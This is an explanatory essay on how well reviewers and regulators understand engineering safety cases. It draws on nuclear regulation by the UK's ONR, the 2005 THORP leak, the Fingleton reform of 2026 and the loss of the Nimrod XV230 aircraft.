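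### How well people judge safety arguments

There is little experimental evidence on this. The study by Greenwell and colleagues is one of the few to use real safety cases. Two of the researchers independently read three cases and marked each step where they thought the reasoning was faulty. They then agreed on a combined list.

| Safety case | Material reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list |
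|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The combined list counts a fallacy once if both reviewers found it. It also leaves out one of reviewer A's findings on the waste store, because the reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound. Both thought the waste store's case was the most compelling of the three.

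Many of the fallacies in the aircraft case involved reasons that did not support the claim. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was about validity. The other three were that various parts of the training had been specified, which could be true of a bad training programme.

The reviewers found surprisingly few of the same problems. Going by the figures for the aircraft case, only 4 of the 29 fallacies appeared on both lists. This is partly because reviewer A stopped marking one repeated error after the first few instances, while reviewer B marked them all. But all four shared findings were in the category that contained this error, and the reviewers agreed on none of the 13 fallacies outside it. For example, each marked two cases of misleading or ambiguous language, with no overlap.

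The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers may have missed. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found 8 fallacies, including 4 of the 10 that reviewer A found, or 40%. If reviewer B also found 40% of all the fallacies in the case, there would be 20. The combined list has 14, so both reviewers would have missed 6.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers' chances of spotting a fallacy were independent, and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. If some were obvious and others subtle, the two reviewers would have missed more than estimated. The numbers are also very small, and there was no answer key, so some of the differences between the reviewers may come from false alarms. Even so, when a second reviewer finds many new problems, a third would probably find more.

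The study has other limitations. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to get a fuller list of fallacies, not to measure agreement between them. They chose safety cases that people without expert knowledge could analyse, and two of the three were preliminary. They judged the reasoning, not the safety of the systems. They drew up a list of 33 fallacies from this study and earlier work on logic, and planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether the list helped reviewers. The 2006 paper has no results from those trials.

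Later work has mostly catalogued problems or asked people about their experience. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories. Its researchers often found papers that presented part of a safety case without mentioning any defeaters. The categories may be useful as a checklist, but the study did not test whether readers would notice the defeaters on their own.

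*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with people who work on safety cases and similar arguments. Twelve of them (63%) had used defeaters to challenge an argument. One interviewee said the best way to gain confidence was a big open discussion between the argument's authors and several reviewers. Another thought people placed too much faith in peer review. Both views are plausible, but interviews can't show how many errors peer review catches.

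Supporters of GSN often say that diagrams make arguments easier to understand. The closest experiments used other kinds of material, and they don't settle the question:

- Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, in *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, describe an online test of 61 professionals with an average of nine years' experience. Participants answered questions about security risks set out in a table or in one of two kinds of diagram. Those with the table gave the most accurate and complete answers. Diagrams with text labels worked better than diagrams that relied on icons.
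- Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic randomly assigned 96 people to read general arguments as text alone or as text with a graph. Those who saw the graph were more likely to weigh the arguments in line with a set of formal principles.
- In *Text vs graphs in argument analysis*, 20 people analysed political debates using text and graph editors. The researchers found advantages and disadvantages to both, and noted how little evidence there was on the subject.

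None of these participants had to decide whether a real system was safe. The results give ONR no strong reason to abandon its policy of letting the dutyholder choose the notation, but they suggest that adding a graph to text, or words to a diagram, can help.

### Leveson's objection: arguing for safety invites bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that the trouble starts before anyone reads the case. Her objection runs roughly as follows:

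1. People can always find an argument that a system is safe, and some evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe.
2. People tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and to interpret evidence in its favour. This is confirmation bias.
3. The authors of a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they will concentrate on the evidence that it is.
4. A regulator that relies on these arguments is therefore more likely to accept an unsafe system than one that requires specific precautions and checks that the developer has taken them.

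Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Advocates of safety cases can accept that people are able to argue for almost anything and, like Rushby, demand much more of the argument. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) aims for indefeasible confidence, and tests an argument's logic, its probabilities, its ability to withstand challenges and the risks that remain. These tests would rule out the bad arguments that concern Leveson if reviewers can recognise them. Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers overlapped little in what they found, which is a reason to doubt that reviewers can reliably recognise bad arguments.

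There is also wide agreement that confirmation bias is a problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), of the University of York, a centre of safety case research, call the risk credible in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) makes the stronger claim, citing research, that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

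The main disagreement is about whether a safety case has to be one-sided. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, concedes that people often accuse current practice of presuming from the start that the system is safe enough. It argues that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search systematically for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. Developers can also write a "countercase" arguing that the system is not safe. These methods bring much of what Leveson wants into the safety case itself.

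It does not remove the authors' incentive to choose objections they can answer. In the 2024 interview study, the researchers noted that a case could fill up with defeaters that might as well have been ordinary claims, which might artificially increase confidence. A developer that lists fifty defeaters and resolves them all may look thorough even if it has missed the most important one.

Habli and colleagues also reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only when the system is finished. The timing matters because an engineer who finds a flaw in the argument at the design stage can change the design. After construction, engineers are far more tempted to defend what they have built. This reply holds when the case develops with the plant, as ONR expects, but not when someone writes the case at the end to obtain permission.

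Leveson's comparison between regulatory systems is harder to assess. One contributor to the *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* thread disputed it from experience. The contributor knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment in civil aerospace, where certification works differently, and under safety case regimes, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached the two, but this is one person's impression.

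Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so a higher accident rate does not show that safety cases made it more dangerous. A fair test would compare similar operations under different regimes.

The defenders have no such test either. Habli and colleagues describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, and much of it comes from interviews and accounts of individual projects. They want researchers to ask when and how a safety case regime works better than the alternatives.

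Until someone does, Leveson's objection is most worrying when the authors need a particular answer and the reviewer simply follows their argument from the top down. An ONR inspector who first works out what an adequate case should contain is less exposed to the authors' bias, at least in the parts the inspector samples.

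## How nuclear safety cases became hard to understand

ONR's 2022 guide lists faults that its inspectors have repeatedly seen in safety cases, grouped under ONR's eight qualities of a good case. The list includes no sites, dates or numbers, so readers can't tell which faults are most common. It helps explain how competent engineers come to write cases that their colleagues can't follow.

### Where readers lose the argument

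Much of a safety case may read like a technical dissertation. ONR found that this often happened because the likely users had little part in writing or reviewing the case, or because nobody tested before sign-off whether they could use it. Such a case can be technically sound but unfit for its purpose. A shift supervisor who wants to know why reactor power is limited might find forty pages on heat transfer and no plain statement of what the limit protects.

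The top-level document, which ONR calls the head document, can grow so long that readers can't find the main claims. This happens when authors repeat themselves or paste in material from supporting reports when a reference would do. Pasting also creates a second copy that somebody has to keep up to date. Suppose engineers correct the shutdown time in a supporting report from 2 seconds to 2.5, but forget the copy in the head document. The safety case now has two shutdown times, and a reader can't tell which one the fuel analysts used.

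Inconsistencies like this are one reason readers can't trace some claims to their evidence, and vague references are another. In the UK EPR's safety case, many paragraphs ended with a reference that could have been to any of several documents.

ONR thought that the way organisations put large cases together could cause these problems or make them worse. Different people write, review and approve each document separately. Once they have signed off the last one, everyone assumes that the whole case is sound. But some faults are not in any single document. In the earlier control rod example, three specialists each got their own part right, and each of their reports would have passed its own review, but nobody noticed that shutdown took half a second too long.

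### How a clear argument can mislead

Other faults on the list are harder to spot, because the text reads well.

Later sections of a safety case can treat an early assumption as fact, although nobody has shown it to be true. In ONR's example, the assumption is that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive a fire. The wording might change from "we assume that the pumps are far enough apart" to "the pumps are separated", with a reference to the layout report, and a reader who sees only the second version has little reason to doubt it.

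The error could matter a great deal. As with the UK EPR's two computer platforms, multiplying the pumps' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently, and a fire that reached both pumps would disable them together. To find the error, a reviewer has to follow the reference back to the original assumption.

A safety case can also count the same safety margin twice. Suppose fuel analysts add 100°C to the cladding temperature they predict, because nobody has tested their computer code on old fuel. Other engineers then discover that the cooling water flows more slowly than planned, which raises the temperature by 60°C, and argue that the 100°C margin covers it. That leaves only 40°C for errors in the code, but the fuel report still lists a margin of 100°C.

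ONR also warned of a "good news culture", in which authors play down difficulties or argue them away. They may move a problem they should have solved to a list of future work with no firm date. When they rely on expert judgement, the experts usually conclude that the plant is fine as it is. ONR pointed out that experts who use their judgement properly must sometimes conclude that a claim fails unless the plant is improved. A reviewer could therefore count how often the experts in a case reached an unwelcome conclusion. If they never did, the reviewer should look harder at how they reached their conclusions.

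The last of these faults is an impressive analysis based on weak data. Probabilistic safety analysis combines the failure rates of many components into an estimate of overall risk. ONR had seen dutyholders use the results to justify doing nothing, without making clear in the summary how little data they had. Suppose a valve has opened in all 50 of its tests, and an analyst assumes that it fails once in 1,000 attempts. A valve that fails once in 17 attempts would have about a 5% chance of passing all 50 tests. The true failure rate could therefore be almost 60 times higher than the analyst assumed, and a reader could not tell this from the final risk figure.

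### A flaw that reached the plant: the THORP leak

ONR based its list on its experience of assessing safety cases, so these are largely faults that reviewers caught. For instance, inspectors noticed the vague references in the UK EPR's case years before anyone built the reactor in Britain. A few of the faults, such as cases that no longer matched the plant after years of modifications, must have occurred at working plants. ONR did not say whether any of the faults had led to an accident.

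A leak at Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England that includes Windscale, shows what can happen when a flawed safety case is in use. The site's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), which opened in 1994, dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 the operator discovered that 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell over at least eight months. The leaked liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium.

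The cell held the liquid and nobody was hurt. But enough plutonium in the wrong shape can start a nuclear chain reaction, and the regulator concluded that some of the measures to prevent one might not have worked. The operator pleaded guilty to breaching its licence conditions and paid a £500,000 fine. THORP did not get permission to restart until January 2007.

The leak began at a tank that hung from supports so that staff could weigh its contents. Livens and Bodel explain the cause in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, drawing on the regulator's 2007 investigation. Stirring the contents made the tank move. The original design restrained this movement, but a modification in 1997 removed the restraint, and the repeated movement eventually broke a pipe connection. Because the change came about during maintenance, it escaped the usual checks on design changes.

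According to THORP's safety case, staff would detect any such leak within a few days. They had two main ways to do it:

- **A level gauge** in the sump, the low point of the cell where leaked liquid would collect. It sounded a "high" alarm if the level rose too far. It also needed some acid in the sump to work properly, and sounded a "low" alarm when there was too little.
- **Samples** from the sumps, which staff were supposed to take every three months and test for uranium.

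Samples taken every three months can't reveal a leak within days, so the claim depended on the gauge. A "low" alarm warned that the gauge might not be working, which made it a sign of a possible defeater for the claim. But the safety case treated only the "high" alarm as significant. The gauge had been in "low" alarm for 85% of its operating time since 2000, and supervisors did not understand why that mattered. When the leak came, the gauge's float was stuck. The gauge still did not show a high level after the operator had found the leak, and a tap on the tube freed the float.

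The samples should have exposed the leak anyway. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, the regulator's investigators found that one sample from August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. Samples from another sump contained 9 grams per litre in November and 60 grams in February 2005. Nobody acted on these results. Teams were unsure who was responsible for them, and some staff had not been trained to use the software that interpreted them. The operator found the leak only when the nuclear material accounts it kept for non-proliferation purposes failed to balance.

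The safety case was partly at fault, but the problem was mostly how it was used. If staff had followed up the August result, they would have found the leak almost eight months earlier, even with a broken gauge and an inadequate case. Livens and Bodel likewise blame most of the failings on people who did not follow existing procedures. But the case made those failings more likely, because it relied on the gauge and included no instruction for operators to treat a failing gauge as a safety problem. Modern Power Systems reported that the operator's own board of inquiry named the safety case among the management systems whose shortcomings contributed to the leak. The board also found a "new plant" culture.

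That culture should have ended in 1998, when a pipe in another cell at THORP leaked. The operator's investigators made 28 recommendations, most of them about sump gauges and sampling, but the operator kept no formal record of which ones it had carried out. This matches another problem on ONR's list, a safety case that takes too little account of incidents at the plant.

The role of review is less clear. Livens and Bodel find no governance failures, but they don't describe how the regulator or the operator's independent assessors had examined the claim about detecting leaks. A reviewer who asked what would defeat that claim should soon have considered the gauge, and then its "low" alarm.

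### How often inspectors misread cases

There is very little public evidence about inspectors misunderstanding safety cases. ONR's list covers dutyholders' faults and has no equivalent for inspectors. ONR publishes many of its assessment reports, but an inspector who misunderstands an argument usually won't know it, and so can't record it. The mistake might be discovered after an accident, or if another inspector later examined the same part of the case. The best-documented British example of people accepting a safety case they did not understand is that of the Nimrod, a military aircraft.

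Inspectors can also err by objecting to a sound argument. There is more testimony about this error, mainly from people with an interest in the outcome. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (Fingleton, 2025), says that individual inspectors may concentrate on minor detail and lose sight of the wider effects on a project. It also cites an independent study of ONR's culture, which found that staff tended in practice to avoid risk and protect the organisation's reputation. Neither finding shows that inspectors misread arguments, because an inspector can understand a minor point and still give it too much weight.

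Nobody can therefore say how often inspectors have misunderstood a safety case, or whether longer cases make it more likely.

### Why the documents grew

Fingleton attributes the growth of safety cases mostly to incentives. Dutyholders want to avoid challenges from the regulator, because a challenge can delay a project and damage their reputation. Extra analysis costs much less than a delay, and many dutyholders face little pressure to save money. Dutyholders and regulators have also handed much of the assessment work to consultants, who Fingleton thinks have little reason to keep it simple.

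Dutyholders sometimes guess wrongly at what the regulator wants. One told the Taskforce that it had decided against building with factory-made modules, which could have saved a lot of time and money. It said this was partly because the regulator would not have liked the idea, but the regulator said that nobody had asked it.

The industry has tried to improve its own practice through its Safety Case Forum, which writes guides to good practice, including *Right First Time*. ONR noted in 2022 that much of the Forum's guidance was meant to fix problems with how dutyholders produce safety cases. The Forum also has access to ONR staff when ONR updates some of its own guides, according to the Nuclear Institute's *About the Safety Case Forum*.

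Trying to get a safety case right first time can help its readers if the author tests a draft on the operators who will use it. It can also harm them if the author keeps adding material until the regulator has nothing left to ask. Fingleton saw too much of the second approach, and blamed the desire for "right first time" success for costly measures that went far beyond what ALARP requires.

The Review gives few direct figures on the length of safety cases. Fingleton wrote that approvals for nuclear projects often produce documents of tens of thousands of pages, but this includes environmental assessments and planning applications as well as safety cases. The evidence is also hard to check, because the Taskforce's report does not directly cite the responses it received from regulators, industry and others, partly so that people would speak openly. The complaint about complexity is plausible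 and matches ONR's own list, but readers outside the Taskforce cannot work out from the report how much longer safety cases have become.

The length of a safety case is a separate problem from cost. One of the Review's examples of expensive regulation is the non-computerised backup that EDF and AREVA added to the UK EPR. At Hinkley Point C, it required 76 more equipment cabinets for each of the two reactors. Designing the backup took over a decade, and the changes added hundreds of millions to the project's cost. A shorter safety case would not have saved that money, because the regulator objected to the reactor's design.

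### The reset of 2026

Fingleton recommended a "reset" of safety cases by March 2026, in which dutyholders and regulators would remove duplication and shorten the cases overall. Reed Smith's *UK Government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government accepted all 47 of the Review's recommendations in principle and promised to implement them by the end of 2027.

ONR's main response so far is the guide it issued in June 2026. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, ONR said it wanted safety cases to be practical documents that dutyholders actively use. The new guide replaced two old ones, on safety cases and on periodic reviews. It runs to about 44 pages, compared with 39 for the old guide to safety cases alone.

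ONR also shortened the list of common problems:

| Problem in the 2022 guide | What the June 2026 guide has instead |
|---|---|
| The case reads like a technical dissertation | Highly technical language that users can't understand |
| Repetition and cut and paste swell the head document | Too much detail in the head document, through poor summarising |
| People approve documents one by one and assume that the whole is sound | Separate documents that don't work well together |
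| Authors treat an early assumption as a fact | No equivalent in the list |
| A "good news culture" | The same, in similar words |
| An impressive analysis based on weak data | Dutyholders use an analysis to justify doing nothing, without highlighting its limitations |

ONR also added some new problems, including excessive caution without justification and needless repetition of work done for other purposes.

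The new list is quicker to read, but it explains less about causes. An inspector who reads that documents don't work well together may not realise that the approval process could be the cause. The missing entry about assumptions is a bigger loss, because that fault is hard to see in a finished case. ONR still expects authors to identify their key assumptions and the basis for them. An experienced inspector will know why, but a new one would have learned more from the fire example.

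ONR consulted on the revised SAPs from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). New guidance may not change much by itself. S&P Global quoted Finnerty, the chief nuclear inspector, as saying the reset would require "a mindset shift by regulators and industry".

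### Would shorter cases be safer?

Fingleton argues that long, complex safety cases may defeat their own purpose, because readers can't pick out what matters. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report described this as a choice between real safety and "paper safety", although the Taskforce (2025) also found that British regulation was generally effective in keeping plants safe.

The arithmetic of sampling partly supports the reformers. In the earlier example, an inspector who sampled 40 of 400 claims had a 10% chance of catching a single fatal flaw. If removing repetition left 200 claims, the same sample would have a 20% chance. But if the cuts also removed the report showing that the computer code was tested only on fresh fuel, the inspector might pick the flawed claim and see nothing wrong with it, unless they noticed that the report was missing.

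The main objection to the reset is that people who don't understand the risk may use simplicity as a pretext for shortcuts. Fingleton recognised this, and the Review warns against such "misdirected simplification". Guerra and Khlaaf raise a related objection, that AI companies' demand for energy is putting pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety methods without tested alternatives. Their argument is about methods of controlling risk, such as the principles for limiting radiation doses, so it applies only indirectly to the length of documents.

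THORP gives some support to the objection. Its safety case did not explain why a "low" alarm mattered, and an editor keen to cut could easily have removed such an explanation as a minor detail. But a supervisor would probably have missed one in the middle of a very long document.

ONR's 2022 complaint was mainly about detail in the wrong place. Safety case writers can fix this without losing anything by moving the detail out of the head document and into a report that they cite clearly. Fingleton wants the whole case to be shorter, which means deleting some material. Deleting duplicates does no harm and usually makes the case easier to maintain, but deleting the only record of why an engineer chose a particular limit could leave a future operator unable to tell whether the limit is safe to change.

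The Fingleton Review found that several layers of reviewers in the defence sector were examining the same technical detail. It recommends that the people closest to the work do most of the technical review, while later layers mainly check processes and high-risk areas. But a second technical review can find new faults, as it did in Greenwell and colleagues' study. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60% of serious flaws, together they miss 16%, compared with 40% for one reviewer. The Review argues, however, that overlapping reviews confuse responsibilities and take attention from other issues. Reviewers may also take less care if they expect somebody else to check the same pages.

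An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could take a real safety case, plant some flaws in it, and have the people who wrote it prepare a shorter version. They would then give each version to a separate group of inspectors, allow both groups the same amount of time, and count the flaws each group found. Some of the flaws should be detectable only from details that an editor might cut, or the test would favour the short version. The researchers should also ask operators to explain the plant's main limits, because the reset is meant to help them.

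ONR's own records could give an earlier sign of whether the reset is working than accident figures, which will be of little use for many years because serious nuclear accidents in Britain are rare. Its inspectors already rate formal submissions green, amber or red when they first arrive. If the reset works, more submissions should be rated green, and inspectors should need to ask fewer questions about what an argument means. If authors are cutting too much, inspectors will more often have to ask for missing evidence.

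## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case approved without being understood

The Nimrod was a military aircraft, and ONR played no part in reviewing its safety case. But ONR's 2022 guide summarised the lessons of the aircraft's loss for nuclear inspectors and encouraged them to read the official report, because those lessons matched some of what ONR had seen in nuclear safety cases. The report is also unusually detailed about the people who approved the safety case, including what they failed to read.

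### The fire aboard XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod XV230 refuelled in flight during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. The burning part of the fuselage had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it. Radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards the pilot of another aircraft reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

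The Defence Secretary ordered an independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, whose report was published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Review had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence (MOD) premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. But Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the Review had shown its independence beyond doubt through its conclusions and by naming people.

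The likely cause of the crash was fuel that collected in a compartment next to one of the fuel tanks and caught fire on a hot-air duct, according to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, although it may have leaked from a coupling. Investigators photographed the crash site and recovered recording equipment, but the presence of enemy forces cut their work short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records that BAE Systems, which wrote most of the safety case, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined". But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and a sound safety case would have had to deal with fuel reaching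 the duct from any source.

The danger had built up in three stages. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor company connected an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

### How three organisations produced and approved the case

The MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years. Work on its safety case had begun the year before. BAE Systems, which had inherited the original manufacturer's business, carried out the first two phases. The MOD team that managed the Nimrod fleet carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. They finished the safety case in 2005, and it cost £400,000 according to Aerossurance.

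Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fleet with a 5% chance of a catastrophic fire each year would still have about a 21% chance of going 30 years without one (0.95³⁰). The early years are also no evidence that the refuelling equipment was safe, because the Nimrod did not yet have it.

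BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". These figures overlap, because the hot duct (Hazard H73 in the safety case) was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for "further work".

BAE Systems then handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave (2017) wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. The company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

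The MOD team believed it. The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision, and did not read the company's reports carefully. After signing off BAE Systems' work, the team dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the risk from the hot duct as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check, but it never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports.

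In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod, XV227. This was another chance to notice the problem, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call". But according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what the burst meant for the safety case.

At each step, a fairly simple question could have exposed the problem:

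| Step | Who could have asked | Question | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the hazards | BAE Systems | What keeps leaked fuel away from the hot duct? | A finished argument for others to comprehend |
| Handover | MOD team | How many hazards are still open? | The ability to restate what the case had and had not shown |
| Independent advice | QinetiQ | What evidence supports each risk rating? | Any reading of the reports |
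| Rating the remaining hazards | MOD team | What must be true for this risk to be tolerable? | Knowledge of what the rating depended on, and what would defeat it |
| Use | Crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base | Does this match how we fly and maintain the aircraft? | Any part in the case, which few of them knew existed |

### Unread or misunderstood?

Most of these failures happened before anyone tried to follow the argument. A reviewer could have seen that a large share of the hazards were still open without understanding fuel systems. Checking five hazards at random would have given a 92% chance of finding at least one open (1 − 0.6⁵). The Nimrod case is therefore strong evidence that organisations can approve a safety case without reading it properly, but it provides little evidence about how well a careful reader would have understood it.

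The "Tolerable" rating is the clearest failure of comprehension, because the MOD team considered the hazard and reached a conclusion about it. The rating could be right only if fuel was very unlikely to reach the duct, or very unlikely to burn if it did. Both were doubtful, because the Nimrod had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and the duct could reach about 400 degrees. The crew also had no means of putting out a fire there. Haddon-Cave called the basis for the team's ratings "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

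The MOD could also have reduced the risk by ending in-flight refuelling. The Defence Secretary said in a Ministry of Defence statement after the Review that the Nimrod fleet had stopped refuelling in flight since the accident. The MOD might have resisted this change in 2004 because it would have restricted the aircraft's missions, but an honest assessment of the hazard would at least have forced someone to consider it.

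BAE Systems failed in a different way, because it knew it had left hazards open and hid how many there were. Clearer writing wouldn't have helped much if the company didn't want its customer to notice.

Haddon-Cave thought that pressures within the MOD partly explained why its team paid so little attention, but did not excuse the team's failures. The Review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes years of reorganisation and a target of cutting the cost of military support by 20%. The team's leader had an unusually wide job and felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a layer of senior oversight. In 1998 a review team warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level" comment. These pressures also limit what better documents could have achieved, because even a shorter safety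 case would not have helped a manager who had no time to read it.

### Why military safety cases were hard to understand

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Several help explain how a reader could accept a case without understanding it, though the list doesn't show that each one contributed to the loss of XV230.

Many safety cases were long, repetitive and obscurely written, and full of impenetrable detail. Haddon-Cave thought consultants often added material to justify their invoices or to give a report a "thud factor". The cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a reader could work through hundreds of pages without learning which hazards mattered most.

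Project teams routinely paid consultants to write safety cases, and some of those consultants had never seen the aircraft or vehicle. A footnote in ONR's 2022 guide records that a BAE Systems employee who worked on the Nimrod case called the paperwork "bumpf". Haddon-Cave said the MOD team had "outsourced its thinking". But outsourcing doesn't fully explain the failure. Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod case in 2017 as "entirely outsourced", whereas the Review's summary shows that the MOD team carried out the third phase itself. Contractors had left the hot duct hazard unresolved, and the MOD team then wrongly rated it as tolerable.

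Organisations often produced safety cases only because the rules required them, and followed a standard format. In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared them. Auditors made this worse by checking the process rather than the content. An auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod case had an author, an independent adviser and signatures without learning anything about the duct.

Safety cases were self-fulfilling because their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. For older aircraft, this often meant collecting decades-old design documents, which Haddon-Cave compared to archaeology. These documents can show that engineers followed the standards of 1969, but they can't reveal a danger that the engineers overlooked or that a later modification introduced.

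Haddon-Cave also endorsed a list of seven traps by Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York. Kelly's "biggest bear-trap" is the document-centric view, in which the aim is to produce a document rather than a compelling argument. Under this view, handing over the Nimrod reports looked like finishing the job, even though much of the analysis was missing.

The imbalance of skills is that fewer people can challenge a safety case than can write one. The MOD appeared to have filled this gap, because QinetiQ had the job of challenging the Nimrod case. But appointing a reviewer achieves little unless that person knows what to ask and has read enough to ask it.

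Another trap Kelly described is the "illusion of pictures". Large, colourful diagrams of an argument can make authors and readers overconfident, but the number of boxes does not show how good the reasoning is. The experiments on tables and diagrams described earlier mostly measured how accurately people read them, so they do not settle whether diagrams cause the overconfidence that concerned Kelly.

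Kelly also warned about approximations to the truth. A diagram might claim that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a separate hazard log, where the status of the hazards is much less clear-cut. A reader can catch this by checking the log.

### What Haddon-Cave told the nuclear industry

In June 2017 Haddon-Cave, by then a High Court judge, gave the keynote speech at a conference in Birmingham on whether nuclear safety cases were fit for purpose. He said that the military regime had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, and that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people false reassurance.

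He stressed that these problems were neither new nor confined to the armed forces. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints some years before the Nimrod accident. A senior railway inspector told the inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

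Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable, but rename them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", and that the people who operate and maintain the equipment should have a major role in writing them. He also passed on advice from York that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, since no system is absolutely safe.

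Some of this anticipates the reset of 2026, and most of it fits nuclear practice. The exception is Haddon-Cave's recommendation that the regulator own a single risk case for each type of military equipment. ONR wants the dutyholder to own the case, and if ONR owned it, its inspectors would be judging their own organisation's work. The recommendation made more sense for the MOD, which both flew the aircraft and regulated them.

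The old military definition of a safety case required a structured argument supported by evidence. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace it with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". His definition is shorter and avoids presuming that the system is safe, but it no longer requires an argument. That is a weakness, because BAE Systems' presentation had seemed like reasonable confirmation to the people in the room.

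### How much of this applies to nuclear power

Experts disagree about how much one accident can show about safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. Wilkinson objected that Leveson's critique of safety cases focused too much on this one well-known failure, which occurred under what was only "called a safety case regime".

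Wilkinson's objection is a good one if the question is how often safety cases fail. People studied the Nimrod case closely because an aircraft exploded, and nobody knows how many other safety cases were approved unread with no accident afterwards. It is also unclear whether the aircraft would have been safer without a safety case. The design flaws were already there, and Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to find them. The safety case did harm mainly if it took money from better safety work or stopped people looking for hazards.

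Nuclear regulation differs from the Nimrod regime in ways that would have made the worst failures less likely. The MOD operated the aircraft, paid for the safety case and approved it. It did not set up a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, until 2010. QinetiQ could advise the ministry but could not ground the fleet, whereas ONR can legally prevent a licensee from passing a hold point.

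ONR's specialists must also write down their reasoning. In a June 2024 report on the Rolls-Royce small reactor, for example, ONR's fault studies inspector recorded which version of the company's safety case the assessment covered. An inspector could still read a safety case carelessly, but would find it hard to write such a report without opening it. Checking even a few of the Nimrod's hazards would very probably have turned up at least one that was still open, which would have been a reason to check the others.

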